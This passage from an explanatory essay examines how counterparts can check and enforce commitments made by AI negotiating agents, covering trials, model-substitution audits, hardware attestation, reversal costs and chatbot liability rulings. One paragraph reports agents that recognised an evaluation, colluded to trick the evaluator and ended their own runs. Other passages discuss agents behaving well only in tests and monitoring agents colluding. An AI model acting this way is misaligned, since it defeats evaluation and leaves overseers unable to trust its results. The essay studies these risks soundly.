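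Operators may have good reason to refuse such tests. A counterpart that can negotiate 300 times with a copy of a purchasing agent will probably find the highest price it accepts. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe the same problem between two countries on the brink of war. One could avoid the war by letting inspectors confirm that its army is strong, but the inspectors would also learn where its defences are weak, so it may refuse the inspection and end up fighting. Their solution, still theoretical, is a device that discloses information only to a counterpart whose own device meets set conditions. Both sides could more simply hire a tester who reports only the breach rate.

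### When the agent recognises a test

Trials also mislead if the agent can tell them from real business. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, study games between programs that have some information about each other. In their terms, a player has undetectable deviations if it can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the other side but acts differently. They prove that if both players can do this, the pure-strategy equilibria lead to the same outcomes as in the ordinary game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players defect, as they would if they knew nothing about each other.

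If a counterpart sees only how a program behaves on test inputs, the program can still behave differently on every other input. Testing can therefore deter cheating only if the agent can't tell a test from the real case.

There is some evidence that agents can recognise an evaluation and act on that knowledge. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports by OpenAI and the research organisation METR on a 2026 incident involving OpenAI agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents worked together to trick the evaluator, and some ended their own runs to get information for the others. This is worrying for anyone who plans to rely on test results, but it doesn't show how often a negotiating agent would recognise a trial, or whether it would keep its word only in trials.

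Trials are much weaker evidence if the agent recognises even some of them as tests. Suppose an agent recognises 90% of trials and always behaves well in those. If it completes 300 trials without a breach, only about 30 of them show how it behaves when it believes the deal is real, and 30 such trials rule out only breach rates above about 9.5%. The counterpart wouldn't know which 30 they were, or that the number was so low.

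A tester can make a test harder for the agent to recognize by copying real messages, amounts and delays. The counterpart could also start with small real deals, but an agent can easily tell a small deal from a large one. In Payne's nuclear simulations, Claude Sonnet 4's behavior at low stakes poorly predicted its behavior at high stakes.

### Which model is answering

Test results apply only to the model that was tested. Even the operator may not know which model is running if it buys access through an API, where a provider runs the model and returns its output. The provider can save money by sending some requests to a cheaper model.

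Asking a model to identify itself is a poor check. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that models could often name their family or developer but rarely their size or version. A system prompt telling them that they were Llama, made by Meta, fooled many of them. The classifiers that Cai and colleagues trained to distinguish a model's output from that of a compressed version of it did no better than guessing.

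Statistical tests do better. *API-TAIL* (2026), a preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test that needs only the returned text. It works as follows:

1. The auditor sends about 200 ordinary requests and collects the answers.
2. The auditor runs its own copy of the advertised model and calculates how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it.
3. Honest providers use different settings, which tend to make all the answers more or less surprising together. The auditor adjusts for this shift.
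4. The auditor counts the answers that are still very surprising, and flags the provider if there are more than honest settings would normally produce.

The answers cost less than $0.16, and the analysis takes two to eight minutes on one graphics processor. The researchers tried the test on 26 services they had classified as honest, and the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% for each. They then simulated a provider that claimed to serve Qwen3.8-27B but used another model for 10% of requests. The table gives the percentage of audits that detected the substitution, for answers of up to 30 and up to 400 tokens.

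| Model used for 10% of requests | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B from an outside provider | 33 | 69 |
| Qwen3.6-27B from its developer | 42 | 0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73 | 100 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 83 | 99 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100 | 100 |

The test easily detects a completely different model, but it can miss a previous release of the same size. With long answers, it detected Qwen3.6-27B in most audits when the answers came from one provider and in none when they came from another. Missing a previous release matters to a counterpart because how readily a model keeps agreements can change a lot between releases.

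The method also requires a copy of the advertised model's weights, which outsiders don't have for closed models such as Claude or GPT. It is designed to treat an added system prompt as an honest difference between providers, so it can't detect that an operator has told its agent to default on the last payment.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) aims more broadly to detect any change in behaviour, including changes from fine-tuning or an inserted prompt. But a test that reacts to every change will also react to harmless ones. When the API-TAIL researchers recalibrated this test to accept honest providers' settings, it never detected a 10% substitution in their trials with short answers. This comparison comes from the developers of a rival method, but the basic difficulty is real, because a test can't accept honest prompt changes and detect dishonest ones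 unless it can distinguish them.

A dishonest provider can also try to recognise the audit, sending familiar test questions to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one, as Cai and colleagues describe. The rank-based test therefore uses requests designed to look like ordinary traffic. Cai and colleagues got stronger results from log probabilities, which show how much probability the model assigned to each word it wrote. In March 2025, however, 4 of the 11 providers they surveyed did not supply them.

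An operator can use these tests to check its provider. A counterpart in a negotiation usually can't run them, because it sees only the messages the agent sends and knows little about the context that produced them.

### Attestation and proof

Hardware can give more direct evidence of what is running. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that its owner can't secretly alter. In a process called attestation, the hardware computes a fingerprint of the loaded software when a service starts and signs it with a key the manufacturer built into the chip. The counterpart compares the fingerprint with that of the files the operator promised to use. The fingerprint can cover the weights and, if the operator sets up the service that way, the system prompt and the scaffold.

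A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of trust in the chip. The provider publishes a fingerprint of the weights and later attaches a certificate to each answer showing that a model with that fingerprint produced it. Anyone can check the certificate without seeing the weights.

Cai and colleagues wrote in 2025 that such proofs required substantial extra computation for large models. They considered trusted hardware more promising because it slows the model less, but it requires particular chips and a provider willing to use them. API-TAIL still assumed in 2026 that commercial services return only text, which suggests that customers did not yet normally receive attestation.

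Neither method shows that an agent will keep its commitments. A counterpart that knows which weights and prompt are running still needs the 300 trials to measure how often that combination breaks its commitments. Attestation then assures the counterpart that it is dealing with the same agent it tested.

A fingerprint is more useful for commitments that depend on code. If it covers a short program that rejects payments above $5,000, the supplier can read the program and see what it does with every amount, without statistics. The supplier would also need to know that the agent has no other way to pay. The operator may not want to show the supplier its prompt or the rest of its scaffold, but an auditor both sides trust could read the files and confirm that they match the fingerprint.

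### How much transparency is enough

Most of these checks give the counterpart only partial knowledge. To study how much knowledge cooperation requires, Duclaux and colleagues simulated eight simple programs playing the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each program receives probabilities for which of the eight it is facing, but can't read the other program's code. It adds up the probabilities of the programs it would cooperate with, and cooperates if the total reaches a threshold called its caution.

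Transparency here is the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this information removes, from 0 to 1. At a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium led to mutual defection when transparency was 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population, in which higher-earning programs became more common, reached full cooperation. At a caution of 0.5, a transparency of 0.14 was enough when the information reflected how the programs behaved, and 0.07 was enough when it reflected how similar their code was.

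Partial knowledge does much less damage here than in Bagwell's example because the information is incomplete but not random. A given program always produces the same probabilities, so chance never makes a cooperative program look like one that cheats. The other program therefore loses nothing by responding to this information. Fingerprinting the same files also always gives the same result, but trials and statistical tests can go wrong by chance.

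The exact thresholds mean little outside the simulation because they depend on the choice of programs, which are far simpler than language models. Some of the results also assume an answer to an unsolved mathematical question. If that assumption is wrong, high transparency still produces full cooperation, but there is no longer a single clean threshold. Duclaux and colleagues also regard this cooperation as a danger, because AI agents that are supposed to monitor each other might collude instead.

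The relationship between caution and transparency is more likely to carry over. More cautious programs needed more transparency to cooperate, and those that demanded certainty cooperated only under full transparency. The counterpart that loses $100 from a breach and gains $1 from a kept promise needs about 99% confidence, which is close to the certainty those programs demanded.

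## Who can undo an agent's commitment, and at what cost

Even a perfect check shows only how an agent is set up at that time. The counterpart also needs the setup to stay the same until the promise falls due. Whether it does depends on who can change it and what the change would cost them.

### The condition

A commitment lasts as long as

C + L > G,

where G is the gain from breach, C is the cost of reversing the commitment, and L is the penalty that the breach would still bring after the reversal. A penalty that the operator can delete, like the one in the earlier Trust Game example, doesn't belong in L. If the penalty is uncertain, L is its average.

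If there are several ways to reverse a commitment, the easiest one determines how binding the commitment is. An operator might spend $50,000 training a model to keep agreements, but the training protects nobody if the operator can switch to another model by changing one line in a settings file.

Reversing a commitment once can also let an operator breach many contracts. In the ContractSim example, the caterer gained $46 by leaving early. If removing a check from the scaffold costs $2,000 in engineering time, no caterer would do it for a single contract, but a caterer with 44 such contracts would profit. A counterpart should therefore compare the cost of reversal with everything the operator could gain from it, which may be far more than the counterpart's own deal is worth.

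### Layer by layer

The times in this table are rough estimates.

| What changes | Who can change it | Time needed | How the counterpart might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Operator, or an employee with access | Minutes | Attestation, or a change in behaviour |
| Instance | Operator, often the user too | Seconds | The new instance doesn't know about the promise |
| Model, by replacement | Operator, or a developer that retires it | Minutes for the operator | Statistical tests, which can miss a similar model |
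| Model, by retraining | Anyone with the weights or access to a fine-tuning service | Hours to weeks | The same tests, or new trials |
| Scaffold | Operator's engineers | Minutes to days | Attestation, if it covers the code |
| Arrangement that needs a third party's consent | Operator and third party together | As long as the third party takes | The third party can tell it |

An operator can get around a trained disposition without editing the model, by starting fresh instances until one obeys. Suppose an agent refuses 95% of the time when its operator tells it to withhold a payment. If the operator can restart it and ask again, 60 independent attempts give about a 95% chance that at least one instance will withhold the payment. A disposition that reliably stops the agent from breaking a commitment on its own initiative may therefore give the counterpart very little protection from a persistent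 operator.

A developer can also end a disposition without intending any breach. In August 2025, OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5, then restored it for paying users after they complained. An operator that rents a model can offer that model's disposition only while the developer keeps serving it. The condition above doesn't cover such cases, because the developer gains nothing from the breach and may not know anybody made a promise. An operator that runs an open model on its own machines avoids this problem, but it can retrain the model whenever it likes.

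Publishing a commitment makes a reversal easier to notice but doesn't prevent it. Anthropic had publicly pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and it rewrote that pledge in February 2026. The pledge was a company policy, not an agent's promise, but an operator that publishes its system prompt can revise it just as freely.

The last row of the table is the only one in which the operator cannot undo the commitment alone. Even then, the operator can try to buy the third party's consent, as the seller could in Schelling's house example. The third party therefore needs to stand to lose more by consenting than the operator could offer, as an escrow company does if its whole business depends on refusing. A blockchain contract leaves nobody to bribe, provided its developers kept no key that lets them change it.

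### Whether commitment is cheap for software

Some people expect AI systems to find commitment much easier than humans do, because software can be copied and inspected. Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* examines this idea for a future in which several systems far more capable than today's compete and none dominates. Early writers on AI safety imagined that such systems would read each other's source code. They thought two systems whose goals were expressed as utility functions, formulas that score outcomes, might even merge those formulas and act as one.

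Leskelä thinks this fits current AI poorly, because training produces systems that are as messy and opaque as brains. Researchers still can't fully explain the nervous system of a worm with 302 neurons, although they have a map of its connections. Humans also share an evolutionary history that adapted them for cooperation, so two AI systems with different training might understand each other less well than two people do.

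Those who think agents can easily make binding commitments can reply that nobody needs to understand the weights. A counterpart with a copy of the agent could test it in thousands of situations where it would gain by betrayal, which no human negotiator could undergo. The agent's owner could then commit to using exactly that copy. I find this the best argument for their view, but it works only if the agent can't tell the simulations from real deals and the owner hands over a copy.

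The pessimistic argument is that whoever can write an agent's commitment can also rewrite it, or run a second copy of the agent without it. A company could show a supplier an agent with a locked $5,000 limit while another agent, with no limit, places orders from another server. Leskelä similarly argues that an agent that redesigns itself to be readable may first have changed something in its surroundings, where someone inspecting its code wouldn't look. Simple automatic devices have the same weakness, since the agent that built one still exists and may have left itself a way out.

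Because a company can run many copies of an agent, the best solution is to bind the asset instead of the agent. If the money for a delivery is in escrow, no copy can spend it. This works for anything that only one party can hold at a time, such as money, goods or a signing key, but it fails for information, which can be copied. Hammond and colleagues describe promising to erase a counterpart's secret as a possible advantage of software, but an AI system that made this promise would have to show that nobody had copied the secret first.

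Leskelä also considers getting help from other systems:

- Several AI systems could jointly build a much more capable arbitrator that judges whether commitments are sincere. Since they would all watch its construction, no single one could easily bias it. But the arbitrator would have to stay well ahead of the systems it judges, which would be expensive, and the extra trade it made possible might not cover the cost.
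- Trust could instead pass along a chain. If A trusts B because they share components, and B trusts C because of their history, then A and C can deal through B. This is cheaper but loses reliability at each step. If each link is right 90% of the time, independently, a chain of two is right 81% of the time.
- A principal could appoint a delegate with different aims, as a company might tell a manager to stay in a market whatever the profit. Rivals will take the manager's threats seriously only if they believe that the owners won't change the instructions.

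For the last case, Leskelä suggests training the delegate for a single negotiation while the counterpart watches. That could establish the delegate's goals during the talks, but an agent still has to carry out the agreement afterwards, and that agent may be as opaque as before.

Most of these methods need the other side's help. A trading partner has a reason to pay for proof that a promise is sincere, but the target of a threat would rather not see proof, so Leskelä expects costly verification to favour cooperative commitments over extortion. Simple automatic devices are the exception, because they suit destructive threats and can't represent the terms of a complicated trade. They can also go off by mistake, and false alarms in nuclear warning systems have nearly caused launches.

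Operators can easily write a restriction into software, but giving up the power to remove it is much harder. Doing so also takes away their ability to correct mistakes, and many will reasonably decide that the extra credibility isn't worth it.

### What *Moffatt v. Air Canada* decided

Courts can impose a penalty that an operator can't remove by editing its own files. The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It answered that customers could apply within 90 days of the date of their ticket, even if they had already travelled. Air Canada's actual policy, given on a page linked from that answer, was not to accept applications after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied for the reduction, but the airline refused.

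Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether on a fixed page or from a chatbot. It ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make its statements accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on them and lost money. It didn't find that the chatbot had made a contract or that the airline had to keep its chatbot's promises. Air Canada tried to rely on its contract terms but never produced them, so the tribunal couldn't consider them. The airline also didn't explain how the chatbot worked, so the tribunal made no specific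 findings about language models.

Whether a promise is binding affects what a customer can recover. Moffatt won partly because the tribunal accepted that Moffatt wouldn't have flown at the last minute for the full price. A traveller who would have bought the same ticket anyway might have recovered nothing. If the promise had been binding, that traveller could have demanded the reduced fare.

The sums also make this a weak deterrent. An airline that refuses such a refund keeps C$650.88, but pays C$812.02 if the customer sues and wins. Leaving aside publicity and its own legal costs, the airline profits from refusing unless more than 80% of such customers sue and win.

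### Rulings and rules since then

In May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, reached a similar result. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer association, had sued Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company, because its chatbot wrongly described two of its doctors as medical specialists. Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously. The court rejected this argument, partly because the company had easily fixed the problem with a new prompt instruction and a filter that blocked the German word for a specialist. A system prompt is a weak commitment because the operator can easily edit it, and that ease of editing helped make Aesthetify liable for what its chatbot wrote.

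The court applied unfair-competition law, which forbids misleading advertising, and didn't consider whether a chatbot can make a contract. It banned the claims and threatened fines of up to €250,000 for each further violation. The court allowed an appeal, and the judgment was not yet final in June, according to *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), a case summary by the law firm CMS.

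A Chinese court had reached the opposite result in a case involving an explicit promise by a chatbot. *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay* (Li, 2026) reports that a user surnamed Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about a university, and it gave the wrong location for a campus. When Liang objected, the chatbot offered him 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) if it was wrong and advised him to sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued for 9,999 yuan and lost.

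According to the law firm King & Wood Mallesons in CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), the court held that an AI system can't make a legally binding declaration itself, and that this chatbot wasn't its provider's agent, representative or messenger. The court found no evidence that the provider had used the chatbot to convey an intention to pay compensation. It also held that Liang couldn't reasonably rely on the offer, because such output is unpredictable.

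The three rulings come from different legal systems and involve different facts. Air Canada and Aesthetify used their chatbots to tell customers about their own services. The Chinese provider offered a tool for questions on any subject, with warnings that it might be wrong. An operator that sends an agent to negotiate its contracts looks much more like Air Canada, though none of the cases involved a negotiating agent.

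In the United States, McDermott Will & Emery's *Can Chatbot Interactions Lead To Enforceable Contracts* (2024) compares a chatbot to a dog that fetches beer from a shopkeeper, who bills the owner. The owner has to pay even for trips nobody authorised, because the dog is an instrument for making contracts. On this view, a chatbot binds the company if customers reasonably understand that it can. According to KSL's *What is a company's obligation when AI chatbot makes a promise*, a warranty company's chatbot told a customer who asked for the maximum payout of $3,000 that it would "proceed with the payout option". He could argue that it was reasonable to believe this, since he says his contract already allowed a cash payment.

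Legislators and regulators mostly no longer accept the excuse that the AI acted by itself. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes AB 316, a 2025 California law that bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm". They can still dispute whether the harm was foreseeable. In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) tells businesses that they are as responsible for an AI agent as for an employee. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) mentions fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover, which would be a much stronger deterrent than having to pay C$812.

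The CMA also tells businesses to refine an agent's prompts quickly if something goes wrong. An operator that locked its prompt to reassure counterparts could find this hard. It would be safer to lock only the promise, for example by putting money in escrow, and leave the rest open to correction.

### A model law for automated contracts

The Model Law on Automated Contracting, from the UN's commission on international trade law (UNCITRAL, 2024), is a template that has no force until a country enacts it. Under it, a contract isn't invalid merely because no human reviewed what an automated system did to form it. The system's actions count as those of the person who uses it for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. That person can't disown the actions merely because the outcome was unexpected.

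Under an optional article, the counterpart can't rely on an agent's action if the operator couldn't reasonably have expected it and the counterpart knew, or should have known, that the operator didn't expect it. Suppose a seller tricks a purchasing agent into paying $50,000 for goods worth $5,000. The payment counts as the operator's, but the seller probably can't hold the operator to the deal. The article wouldn't cover an ordinary promise that later becomes inconvenient. Operators will also find it harder to call an agent's mistakes unexpected as evidence about those mistakes accumulates.

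The law covers changing and terminating a contract as well as forming one. According to UNCITRAL's accompanying guide, performance includes non-performance. If an agent wrongly releases a customer from a debt, its operator may therefore have to accept the release, just as it would have to accept a promise.

The Model Law determines whose action it was and leaves the consequences to other rules. A counterpart would still have to prove the terms, show a breach and collect the money. Businesses can reduce the uncertainty by agreeing in advance how to treat their agents' messages. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) provides draft standard terms for this, which the European Law Institute had not yet approved in May 2026.

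### The operator's reputation

An operator also risks losing future business. Reputation did relatively little for cooperation in CoopEval, but the reputations there belonged to the agents. A company keeps its name when an agent instance ends, and customers will usually blame the company for its agent's mistakes. In April 2025, a support bot at the coding company Cursor told a developer that a new policy limited each subscription to one device, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies*. No such policy existed, and Cursor had to answer for the mistake.

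Reputation works without a court and can cover promises too vague to enforce. But it depends on the breach becoming known, and a counterpart that sees only a missing delivery may be unable to tell a broken promise from bad luck. Leskelä adds that a good record is weak evidence when the stakes keep rising. An actor that plans to cheat in the largest deal has good reason to behave well until then, especially if that deal would leave it with little need for future partners.

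The parties can limit this risk by splitting a large deal into small ones. If a $1 million order consists of 100 equal deliveries, each paid for on arrival, a buyer that defaults once gains at most $10,000 and loses its profit on all later deliveries. The last payment remains the weak point, as it was in ContractSim, so the seller still needs a deposit, a court or the prospect of another order.
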